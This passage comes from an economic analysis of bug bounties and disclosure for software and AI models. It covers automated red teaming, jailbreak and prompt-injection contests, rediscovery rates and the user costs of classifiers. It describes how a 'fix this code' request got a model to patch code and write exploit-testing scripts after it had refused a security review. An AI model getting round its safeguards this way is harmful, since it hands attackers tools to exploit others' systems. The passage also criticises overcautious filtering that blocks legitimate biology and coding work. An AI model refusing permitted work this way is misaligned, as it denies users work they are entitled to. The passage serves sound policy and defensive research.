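Several other large companies have also raised pay for the flaws they most want, so the contrast with them is smaller than it seems. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million. Google later raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and favoured flaws that are harder for AI tools to find, while cutting what it pays for flaws in Chrome, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google's own AI tools now find many ordinary flaws, including more than 500 of one common type in its web applications, so it has less reason to buy them from outsiders. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports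 that Google still expected its total payments to rise in 2026, from a record $17.1 million the year before.

OpenAI is unusual because it raised its middle rewards the most. It may have been catching up with other companies. A critical flaw in ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, about what GitHub pays its invited researchers.

OpenAI also has more to gain from a real flaw than an open-source project does. If a report prevents an expected loss of $200,000, a company can afford $3,000 for checking and $30,000 for the finder. For curl, the same flood of reports takes up the evenings of a few maintainers, who receive no money when an attack is prevented. Much of OpenAI's code is private, so outsiders can't scan it as they can curl's, which should reduce the number of low-effort reports. OpenAI's bonuses for well-made reports and loyalty are another defence, since they direct some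 of the extra money to careful reporters.

AI also makes searching easier for attackers. A company that expects more attackers has a reason to pay more for reports of real flaws, even while it makes bad reports harder to send. These explanations fit OpenAI's choices, but OpenAI may have had other motives.

### AI tools that attack AI models

In automated red teaming, a program, usually another AI model, writes attacks on a model, scores the results and uses the scores to improve its next attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in this way, with attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of their developers had reported success rates near zero. Human contestants also beat the defences they faced.

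Automated attacks can cost as much per success as attacks found through a contest. Gray Swan's prompt injection contest cost less than $5 in prizes for each successful attack. If an automated attempt costs five cents and one in a hundred succeeds, each success costs $5. The main saving comes from repeat testing, because a developer can rerun an automated test overnight whenever it changes a model, while another contest would take weeks and need new prizes.

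Automation also makes it easier to test every combination of model and scenario. That contest had 13 models and 41 scenarios, or 533 combinations. At five cents per attempt, a hundred automated attempts on each would cost about $2,700, and the dull combinations that human contestants tend to avoid would get as many attempts as the rest.

Automation works better when a program can easily check whether an attack succeeded. A program can check whether a prompt injection made an agent send a forbidden email, but somebody has to judge whether a jailbroken answer about biological weapons would help an attacker. Participants in Anthropic's first private bounty learned to score well with answers of little practical use, and an automated tool that made thousands of attempts to raise its score would probably find such answers faster.

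Jailbreak bounties could also attract many AI-written reports that are expensive to check. If a biologist paid $150 an hour needs four hours to check a report, each report costs the company $600. If 5% of reports are valid, the company spends $12,000 on checking per real jailbreak. This cost is another reason to vet participants, as OpenAI does in biology.

People may still be better at finding attacks that differ from anything in the program's starting material, but the evidence is thin. The outside experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage classifier system used automated tools, so their success doesn't show whether the experts or the tools mattered more. A company's testers should combine human expertise with automated tools, because a serious attacker can do the same.

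### Which human findings are still worth buying

A developer should run its own automated attacks first, because paying $500 for a jailbreak it could have found overnight for $20 is a waste unless the reward also stops someone from misusing the jailbreak. It most needs people to find new strategies. In Gray Swan's contest, one participant's template produced 63 successful attacks. A program can now generate such variations for very little money, so the first attack has become more valuable to a developer and the other 62 less valuable. Prizes based on the number of successful attacks therefore reward people for producing variations, the part of the work that machines do best.

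Universal jailbreaks of strong classifiers also remain worth buying, at least while automated tools can't reliably find them without expert help. Reports of mistakes in the software around a model remain worth buying too, such as the error that let participants in Anthropic's bounty see extra text after the classifier had flagged an answer. A program that tries different prompts might benefit from such an error without revealing that it exists. Developers also need experts to judge whether an answer is dangerous, but they can pay them by the hour without offering a prize.

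Companies were spending more on flaws in AI systems before the flood began. SecurityBrief reports that finders earned $2.1 million for such flaws in HackerOne's 2025 figures, up 339% in a year, while the number of reports rose 210%. Spending per report therefore rose by about 40%. These figures cover AI products generally, so they are weak evidence about the price of jailbreaks.

A developer could base its reward for each flaw on how hard the flaw is to find with automated tools. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer would give its automated attacker a fixed budget, say $1,000, to find the same weakness without seeing the report. The person who reported it would get a small reward if the attacker succeeded and the full amount if it failed. The developer would have to publish this rule in advance and let a third party run the test, because the developer would save money whenever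 its own tool appeared to succeed.

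## Whether fixing reported flaws leaves attackers with fewer

Paying for a report of a flaw and fixing it prevents harm only if attackers would have used the flaw and the fix both works and reaches the systems at risk. A report or fix can even do harm if it alerts attackers to a flaw they would otherwise have missed.

A simple test combines these conditions. Let *H* be the harm if attackers exploit a flaw while every system is exposed, and *q* the chance that they would have found it anyway. Let *a* be the chance that they attack once somebody has reported it, and *u* the share of the exposure that stays unfixed. The expected harm is *Hq* if nobody reports the flaw and *Hau* if somebody does, so

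gain from discovery = H(q − au)

Suppose *H* is $1,000,000, *q* is 10% and *a* is 50%. Without a report, the expected harm is $100,000. If somebody reports the flaw and the fix leaves 5% of the exposure (*u*), the expected harm falls to $25,000. If the fix leaves 20%, the expected harm is $100,000 again, and at 40% it is $200,000. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces expected harm only if *u* is below *q* ÷ *a*, which is 20% here.

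If the finder would otherwise have sold the flaw to criminals, *q* is close to 100% and even a poor fix is worth having. Zhou and Hui call this benefit attack diversion. If the finder would never have misused the flaw, *q* is only the chance that an attacker would have found it independently, which is much harder to estimate.

The test leaves out the reward, the cost of searching and what users spend on installing fixes.

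### Whether finding flaws uses them up

An early challenge to the whole practice came from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 paper about ordinary software. He considered a researcher who has just found a flaw and must decide whether to disclose it. Disclosure reduces harm only if

chance of rediscovery × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

Attacks do private harm while only a few attackers know about the flaw, and public harm after everyone has heard of it but many users still haven't installed the fix. A researcher who discloses the flaw makes the public harm certain, while one who keeps quiet risks both harms, but only if an attacker finds the flaw too. This is the same test as above, with *H* as the sum of the two harms and *au* as the public share. If public attacks do 75% of the harm, disclosure helps only if the chance that an attacker will find the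 flaw too is above 75%.

Rescorla thought the chance was far lower. If people find flaws in random order, the chance that anyone finds a particular one is the share of all flaws that people ever find. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 100 of them in its lifetime, that chance is 10%. Nobody can count the undiscovered flaws, but if searching were using up the supply, discoveries should slow down. Rescorla found no convincing slowdown in four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a released program, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. He also pooled 1,391 flaws in a way that exaggerated any decline, and even then people took about two and a half years to find half of them.

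He added that delay has some value even if attackers eventually find every flaw, since most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. He calculated that, at a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if an attacker's discovery would be at least about 12% more harmful than a researcher's disclosure.

He acknowledged that his data couldn't settle the matter. The four systems had between 39 and 111 flaws each, too few to reveal a gentle decline. He also had no measure of how hard people were searching. If half the flaws are gone but twice as many people are searching, they may find flaws as fast as before.

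Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, had better data on when each flaw first appeared. They traced 140 flaws reported between 1998 and 2005 in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, back through the history of the code. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of the study period. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68% of the original flaws by the end. But progress was slow, and half of those reported had survived for at least 2.6 years.

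Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure effort either, so the fall could also mean that fewer people were looking. But the pattern held when Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both became more secure with time, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer than old code.

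Updates keep adding flaws, so the total can stay level even as developers fix old ones. Suppose a program gains 30 flaws a year and its developers remove 30% of its existing flaws each year. The number of flaws will settle at 100. If a bounty raises the share removed to 40%, the number will settle at 75, and attackers will have a quarter fewer flaws to find for as long as the bounty continues.

### How often two people find the same flaw

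Rescorla's argument relied on people finding flaws in random order. Ozment tested this in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited somebody with reporting 182 of the flaws, and 14 of these (7.7%) had at least two independent reports before the fix came out. The true share was probably higher, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone, and people who found a flaw after the fix had little reason to report it.

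Ozment suggested that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools and because they look for similar mistakes after hearing about one. In three months of 2004, for example, 22 flaws became known in software libraries that process images.

If some flaws are much easier to find than others, rediscovery can be common even when the number of flaws is enormous. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws, each of which a serious searcher has a 30% chance of finding, and 980 hard ones with a 0.1% chance each. A searcher will find about seven flaws, six of them easy. A second searcher has only a 0.7% chance of finding a flaw picked at random from all 1,000, but a 26% chance of finding one picked at random from those the first searcher found.

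Three later studies used more data. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used rarely accessible records of more than 200 exploits that their owners had kept secret. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted repeat reports of serious flaws in several products. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) did the same for flaws of all severities in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome.

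| Study | Flaws | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products | Second independent report before the fix | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret exploits | Somebody else found the flaw and made it public | 5.7% a year |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, serious flaws | Report from a second party | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox, serious flaws | Report from a second party | 14% |
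| Herr and colleagues | Android, serious flaws | Report from a second party | 21.9% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, public releases | Report from a second person | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, public releases | Report from a second person | 9.3% |

The rates differ partly because the studies gave the second finder different amounts of time. Repeat reports mostly stop once a company fixes a flaw, which took an average of 81 days for public releases of Chromium. The browser rates can't simply be scaled up for comparison with the annual rate for secret exploits, because rediscovery slows quickly. At a constant pace, 8.6% in 81 days would become about a third in a year, but Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

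A bounty attracts reports of whatever the crowd can find, including many easy flaws, while people who keep exploits for their own use have good reason to choose flaws that others will miss. The secret exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, gave lower figures in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, putting the average shelf life nearer to one year and the maximum at three.

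Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that became public, whereas critics of government secrecy mostly fear that a foreign spy agency will find a flaw the government has kept secret and keep quiet about it too.

Finally, the browser studies disagree about what to count. Herr and colleagues counted only serious flaws, and Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws are rediscovered more often than most others, perhaps because they earn larger rewards. Herr and colleagues also had to revise their first version because it had counted some automatically generated duplicates in Chrome as rediscoveries. Their high rate for Android is based on only 352 flaws. Several of the repeat reports concerned Stagefright, a media-processing library in which a famous flaw had become public in 2015, so Ozment's explanation fits well.

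Atefi and colleagues also found evidence that searching leaves fewer easy flaws to find. Far more outsiders reported flaws in Chromium's public releases than in its development versions (1,297 against 198), and they had much longer to do so before the fix. Yet the rediscovery rate was only about twice as high, 8.6% against 4.3%. This suggests that people find many of the easy flaws during development, so the ones left in the public release are harder to find, and some may stay hidden for years.

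### From rediscovery to attack

None of these rediscovery rates is *q*, and they may well be too high, because the second person to report a flaw is usually another honest researcher. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 exploited flaws among 25,358 Chromium reports (0.15%) and 18 among 6,066 Firefox reports (0.3%). These figures are too low to use as *q*, since fixes prevented some attacks and others probably went unnoticed.

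How complete a fix must be depends heavily on how many of the reported flaws attackers would have found themselves. If they would have found 9% and *a* is 50%, discovery helps as long as the fix leaves less than 18% of the exposure. If they would have found only 0.15%, the fix must leave less than 0.3%.

The value of *a* is also uncertain. Attackers exploited about 12% of the flaws in Ransbotham's data, well below 50%. With *a* at 12% and *q* at 9%, discovery would help even if 70% of the exposure stayed unfixed. This is only partly reassuring, because a flaw with a low *a* will often have a low *q* too. Attackers who ignore a flaw after reading about it would probably also have ignored it if they had found it themselves.

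A company can improve its chances of leaving attackers with fewer flaws by paying for the kinds that attackers use. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected public releases, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported. In Firefox, outsiders rarely reported flaws in the component that attackers exploited most often. Both comparisons are based on few exploited flaws, so they are only hints about where to direct rewards.

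The software studies also predate the spread of AI search tools, which have probably raised *q*, because attackers can run the same tools on the same code as honest searchers. But AI can also help attackers work out from a fix how to exploit the flaw, which raises *a*. If *q* rises from 10% to 30% and *a* from 50% to 75%, discovery helps as long as less than 40% of the exposure is left unfixed, up from 20%. If *a* rises proportionally more than *q*, companies have to get fixes to users faster than before for discovery to help.

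### Applying the test to AI models

A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, so *u* is mostly the share of attack variants that survive the fix. The developer can also make the change without announcing it. Rescorla noted that his results would be different if companies could fix flaws without disclosing them, although he mentioned persistent rumours that attackers examined patches to see what had changed. Users of a hosted model don't receive a patch to examine, so they can only notice that a prompt has stopped working.

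Secrecy lowers *a*, but not below *q*. Attackers who would have found a jailbreak anyway can still find it and use the variants that survive. If the secret holds completely, *a* equals *q*, and the test becomes

gain from discovery = Hq(1 − u)

This can't be negative, so by this test a private report and a quiet fix never do harm, but they may do little good. The table applies the test to invented cases in which *H* is $1,000,000 and *q* is 10%.

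| Case | *a* | *u* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, secret report, fix stops 90% of variants | 10% | 10% | $90,000 |
| Hosted model, secret report, fix stops 40% of variants | 10% | 60% | $40,000 |
| Hosted model, finder publishes the attack, fix stops 40% of variants | 50% | 60% | −$200,000 |
| Open-weight model, published attack, 80% of exposure on old copies | 50% | 80% | −$300,000 |
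| Attack on four companies' models, one company fixes it and publishes | 50% | 75% | −$275,000 |
| Attack on four companies' models, all four learn of it privately and stop 90% of variants | 15% | 10% | $85,000 |

In the second case, the report is worth less than the $50,000 OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak. A reward that large makes sense only if the potential harm is greater, attackers are more likely to find the jailbreak, or the fix is broader.

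### Whether fixes to hosted models hold

In over 99% of cases, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers reported. That would put *u* below 1% if attackers kept using the same technique, but they can adapt. Adapted attacks beat most of the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*. To measure *u*, a developer should pay skilled attackers to try to get around the fix and let them retry as often as a real attacker would.

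The number of attacks that still work after a fix depends on what the developer fixes. One Gray Swan contestant made 63 attacks from a single template. If a developer blocked the exact text of one, the other 62 might still work. If it trained the model to resist the template, most of them might fail, along with many that nobody had written yet. When a company pays for a jailbreak, it should ask the finder for the general method and several variants, and keep some variants out of training to test the fix.

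Even a complete fix for one jailbreak leaves the others. An attacker who can easily switch to another jailbreak loses very little, so *H* should include only the harm that required the fixed one. 0DIN's eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 suggest that attackers often have alternatives. Rescorla cites Anderson's similar argument about software, that a large number of obscure flaws favours attackers because they need to find only one.

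If all of a model's jailbreaks are equally hard to find, fixing a tenth of them makes an attacker's search only about 11% longer on average. Fixing half doubles it, and fixing nine-tenths makes it ten times as long. A bounty that brings in a few narrow jailbreaks a year will therefore hardly slow attackers unless the model has very few jailbreaks to begin with. Broad fixes that block many jailbreaks at once slow attackers much more.

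Old jailbreaks may also return when a developer releases a new model, because the new model may not have learned to resist every attack that its predecessor did. A separate classifier is easier to carry over, as long as the attack doesn't depend on something new in the model. There is little public evidence on this. 0DIN tries its old attacks on each new model, which makes sense only if some still work, but it also profits when customers believe that old attacks still work.

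Developers could provide better evidence by rerunning every jailbreak they have paid for on each new release and publishing the share that still works. They would need to include reworded versions, because a model can learn to refuse the exact prompts in a test without becoming much safer. The same problem affects the benchmark that Gray Swan and the UK institute built from their agent contest.

Some evidence suggests that finding a universal jailbreak now takes longer. Anthropic ran bounties on four successive classifier systems. Only one person found a universal jailbreak of the second system, taking nearly four times the average for those who found one in the first, and no participant found one for the last two. But the numbers are small, and outside experts did break the third system. Anthropic also redesigned its classifiers between tests, so the improvement doesn't show that fixing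 reported jailbreaks one at a time would have worked as well.

Making jailbreaks take longer to find protects people only if attackers give up before finding one. Suppose an attacker is willing to spend 100 hours and has the same chance of success in each. If a jailbreak takes ten hours to find on average, he is almost certain to succeed. If the average is 100 hours, his chance is 63%, and if it is 1,000 hours, his chance is about 10%. AI tools that search overnight let attackers search for more hours, so a developer has to keep raising the average to maintain the same protection.

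### Open-weight models and shared attacks

The maker of an open-weight model can train a safer version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it. This may matter less than it seems for jailbreaks, because someone who wants harmful help from a model on his own computer can already remove its protections, so a published jailbreak adds little.

Prompt injections are more serious, because the attacker doesn't control the copy he attacks. A company that built an email assistant on an open-weight model may be slow to replace its copy. If a finder publishes an attack while most such assistants run on old copies, attackers learn about it at once and most of the victims remain exposed. Each copy should count toward *u* in proportion to its use. If three hosting firms handle 70% of the traffic, the developer can reduce *u* to about 30% by helping them filter the attack before anyone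 publishes it. With *q* at 10% and *a* at 50%, publication would still do more harm than good, so the developer would need to reach some smaller users as well or keep the details secret for longer.

When an attack works on several companies' models, a fix by one company leaves the others exposed. In the table's example of four equally exposed models, a company that fixes its model and publishes the attack prevents $25,000 of expected harm to its own users, while users of the other three models suffer an extra $300,000. The company might reasonably consider its bounty a success, because its own records would show only that a flaw was found and fixed.

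Attackers are also more likely to find a shared attack, because people search for flaws in all four models. If the searchers on each model independently have a 10% chance of finding it, there is about a 34% chance that at least one group will. Fixing the flaw at one company and publishing it then does about $31,000 of net harm instead of $275,000, and private sharing among all four companies becomes much more valuable.

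In Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, attacks that worked on the most robust model often worked on the others too. The attacks kept for one of the weaker models never worked on the most robust one. A flaw found in a well-defended model is therefore more likely to endanger other companies' users, and its developer should warn competitors before publishing anything, even if its own fix already works.

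## What protection costs users

When a company buys a report and fixes the flaw, its users have to install an update, put up with a stricter filter or do without the product during the repair. In *Network Security*, Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010) model a software market in which users weigh some of these burdens for themselves.

### Users who install updates and users who don't

In the model, one company sells software to many users. It sets a price and decides whether to disclose the flaws it learns about and issue updates. Users decide whether to buy the software and whether installing an update is worth the trouble. When the company discloses a flaw, attackers also learn about it, which helps them attack users who haven't installed the update.

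Suppose a company learns of a flaw that attackers have a 25% chance of finding on their own. If it discloses the flaw, attackers are certain to use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Installing the update takes $20 worth of a user's time.

| User | Value of the software | Loss if attacked | Expected cost if the company keeps quiet | Cost if it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $100 | $10 | $2.50 | $10 (doesn't install) |
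| Medium | $140 | $40 | $10 | $20 (installs) |
| Heavy | $250 | $400 | $100 | $20 (installs) |

Disclosure cuts the three users' combined cost from $112.50 to $50, but only the heavy user gains. A user is better off with disclosure only if

chance that attackers would have found the flaw × loss > cost of installing the update

With these numbers, that means a loss of more than $80.

The company may still prefer to keep quiet. It charges everyone the same price, and it earns most when that price is low enough for even the light user to pay. The best price is $97.50 if it keeps quiet and $90 if it discloses, so disclosure reduces its revenue by $22.50 across the three sales but saves users $62.50. A law requiring disclosure would help here. With 20 light users for every heavy one and no medium users, the same law would do harm by raising users' combined cost from $150 to $220.

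Choi and colleagues compare voluntary with compulsory disclosure and also consider bug bounties. They find that a bounty can make society better off. In the example, a report is worth up to $62.50 to the three users if the company then issues an update, and nothing if it keeps quiet. But installing ten separate updates for ten reported flaws would take $200 worth of a user's time. The company could bundle the ten fixes into one update, but users would be exposed for longer.

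Preventing a flaw before release is better for users than buying a report of it later. It saves the three users the whole $112.50, because nobody suffers an attack or installs anything. The company gets little of this benefit. A company that keeps quiet about flaws could raise its price by $2.50 if it prevented this one, or $7.50 across three sales. If the law required it to disclose flaws, preventing this one would be worth $30 in revenue, giving it four times the incentive to invest in security beforehand.

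### Protection that users can't decline

A fix to a hosted AI model reaches every user, so nobody stays exposed by failing to update. But users also can't decline the fix, as they could by skipping a software update. If a new classifier cost each of the three users $20 in blocked requests, the light user would give up $20 to avoid an expected loss of $2.50.

The users who put up with a protection may not be the people who benefit from it. A stricter filter against prompt injection protects the user's own emails and files, but a filter against jailbreaks mostly protects strangers from what other users might do with the model's help. Since a user gets little in return for putting up with a jailbreak filter, he may reasonably prefer a competitor with weaker protections, even if society would be worse off.

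| Cost | Who pays it |
|---|---|
| Blocked harmless requests | People whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as security engineers and biologists |
| Weaker fallback model | The same people, when the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model |
| Extra computing | The developer at first, then perhaps customers through higher prices, lower usage limits or slower answers |
| Identity checks | Professionals who apply for looser restrictions, and people who can't prove who they are |
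| Data retention | Customers with confidential material, and the developer if they leave |

Data retention is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the answers users get. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and stop attacks in progress. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this policy puts it at a real disadvantage with customers. A law firm that sends the model 1,000 confidential documents a day would have to trust Anthropic to store about 30,000 of them securely at any time, or use another model.

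Identity checks shift the burden of strict filters from all users to those who fail or avoid the checks. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for instance, gives life science professionals access to some of its models with looser biology restrictions. A researcher at a large drug company can probably prove her profession easily, but a student or an independent scientist may find it harder and, without verification, would have to work with the stricter filter.

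### The cost of a million harmless requests

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its classifiers. The first raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The second added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| For a million harmless requests | First classifiers | Next generation |
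|---|---|---|
| Extra computing, as a number of unguarded requests | 237,000 | About 10,000 |
| Refusals | 3,800 more than without classifiers | 500 in total |

The first refusal figure is an increase over what the model would have refused anyway, while the second is the share of harmless requests refused. Anthropic compares them directly when it describes the change as an 87% drop. This mismatch doesn't make the new system look better than it is, because a system that refuses 0.05% of harmless requests can't have added more than 0.05 percentage points to refusals. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two tests used different models and traffic. The 1% computing figure comes from a third setting, the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0.

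Most of the computing saving comes from checking fewer exchanges thoroughly. Anthropic's exchange classifier had increased computing use by 50%, so the two-stage system put a check that uses very little computing in front. If a thorough check uses half as much computing as answering the request, and the first check passes on only 2% of exchanges, thorough checks add 1% to the total. The first check can also be oversensitive, because a harmless exchange that it wrongly flags usually just gets a second check, which the user may never notice.

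For users, refusals of harmless requests may well matter more than the extra computing. Suppose a request costs 2 cents to serve, and a refusal wastes two minutes of a user's time, worth $60 an hour. For a million harmless requests, the first classifiers would cost the developer about $4,700 in computing and users $7,600 in wasted time. The next generation would cut those costs to about $200 and $1,000. A developer that looked only at its own computing bill would therefore miss most of the cost of its classifiers.

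An average rate also doesn't show who gets refused. If 1% of the million requests come from chemists and biologists, and all 500 refusals fall on them, one in 20 of their requests is refused. The 0.05% rate also isn't a guide to refusals by Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with a much larger safety margin than any model before it.

### How one report took Fable 5 away from everyone

The most expensive known response to a report of an AI flaw followed tests by Amazon's researchers. They gave Fable 5 programs containing known flaws, and others in which they had planted new ones. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches, and the researchers turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounties, described this method after Anthropic showed her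 the report and asked for her opinion.

A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses in someone else's code. A script that tests a patch may also show how to exploit an unpatched system. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon was mainly concerned that Fable 5 could write such scripts, which security teams also use in their daily work.

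Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, soon raised the company's concerns in a phone call with the White House. Kahn couldn't establish why Amazon had tested the model or when it first contacted Anthropic.

On June 12 the US Commerce Department imposed the export controls by letter, requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. US law treats giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately.

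Anthropic could have used an identity check to keep the models available to verified Americans instead of withdrawing them from everyone. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier.

Customers had been without Fable 5 for about 18 days, or 5% of a year. A classifier would have to block one request in 20 for a year to deny them as much use. In both cases, customers can still use a weaker model.

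### What the government, Anthropic and Moussouris said

In the government's letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official gave further reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that Anthropic had refused to pause the release and that the government needed time to strengthen its own security before the models became available. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problems.

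A person close to Anthropic told Reuters almost the opposite, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts come from anonymous sources. Both could be partly true if one part of the government approved the release and another wanted to stop it.

Anthropic agreed that the technique worked but thought it far too minor to justify withdrawing a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It warned that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Export control experts told Reuters that the legal basis for the order was doubtful, because customers use these models remotely and the existing rules don't control remote access.

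Moussouris objected to treating the behaviour as a flaw. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she argues that finding, fixing and testing are what defenders need a model to do. She predicted that the behaviour couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support is weaker evidence than her objection, because the signatories she knew hadn't read Amazon's report.

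The new classifier stops nearly every use of the reported technique. But Anthropic acknowledges that it also sends more harmless coding requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, as Moussouris had warned. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says this leaves organisations more exposed, especially the many that will never qualify for Mythos 5.

Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so the size of the loss to users is unknown. Its tests suggest that the loss varies by task. Opus 4.8 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Amazon's examples, so the original technique gave attackers little help with that kind of work, and defenders lose little from the fallback. Defenders lose more on harder tasks, where Fable 5 is clearly better.

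Suppose a million coding requests include ten from attackers, and the new classifier stops nine of those along with 5,000 harmless ones. If each wrongly flagged request costs a user the equivalent of $2 in lost time or quality, the total cost to users is $10,000, or about $1,100 for each malicious request stopped. That is a low cost if the request would have led to a serious attack, but it buys no protection if the attacker can get the same help from a weaker model.

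It isn't clear that the classifier changed the government's mind. Lutnick said his department had evaluated the remaining risk of diversion to the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes that it was not immediately clear which specific changes or assurances persuaded officials. A classifier against one technique does little to keep foreign intelligence services away from a model, but Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

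### What the episode shows about buying reports

The response to Amazon's report shows how much users can lose when a developer or a government acts on a single report. The loss depends on the response. If Anthropic had paid $25,000 for the same report and trained the same classifier, the classifier would have blocked just as many of programmers' harmless requests. Because Anthropic didn't buy the report through a bounty, the episode can't show whether rewards bring in more reports or better ones.

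A finder who accepts a bounty usually agrees to keep the flaw confidential while the company assesses it. Such an agreement might have let Anthropic test the technique on other models before anyone outside raised the alarm. But Amazon didn't need the money and could reach the White House directly, so a bounty would probably not have kept it quiet if it believed the danger was serious.

A developer that pays for reports of flaws needs to be free to leave some of them unfixed. Suppose it buys 20 minor jailbreaks a year and trains a classifier against each, and each classifier blocks another 0.05% of harmless requests. If the blocks don't overlap, refusals of harmless requests rise by one percentage point, or 10,000 per million. For the least harmful of the 20, the developer may do better to pay the finder, record the method and watch for misuse. Pressure from a government or the press makes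 that harder, since an unfixed jailbreak looks like negligence even when the fix would do more harm than good.

### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic severely restricted users' biology queries before anyone had reported a particular flaw. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone making a biological weapon significant help they couldn't get elsewhere. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier.

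If 3% of requests concern biology, blocking them all removes 3% of the model's use, while delaying the launch removes all of it during the delay. Users as a whole therefore gain from the early launch, but the loss falls on biologists, doctors and patients. Moussouris mocked the result, citing a case in which a question about bee flatulence seems to have triggered the bioweapons filter.

On August 7, Anthropic introduced a classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. Anthropic consulted internal and outside experts and rewrote the rules it uses to generate the classifier's training data so that they described harmless uses in more detail. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now usually reach Fable 5.

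The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, including those the classifier was right to make, so it doesn't measure mistakes avoided. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, but gives no figure for how many now get through.

Professional biologists gained much less than patients and students. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable Opus 5, so Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Counting blocked requests gives every loss equal weight, even though a scientist designing a new drug may lose the ability that made the stronger model worth using, while a patient who can't get a blood test explained has many other places to ask.

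The biology block also shows what a bounty could save users. A developer that doesn't know where its classifier is weak has to set a wide safety margin everywhere. Skilled testers can find which parts of the boundary attackers can cross, so the developer can relax the rest. Suppose a broad filter blocks 100,000 harmless requests a day, and a $500,000 testing programme shows that half of those blocks add no protection. If each blocked request costs users 50 cents, removing the needless blocks saves them $25,000 a day, and their savings match the programme's cost after 20 days. Anthropic hasn't said whether reports from outside testers contributed to its August update.

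### Patches that cause outages

AI tools have made flaws in ordinary software easier to find without making updates easier to install. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) attributes the count to the security firm Qualys. The count includes flaws found without a reward as well as those found for a bounty.

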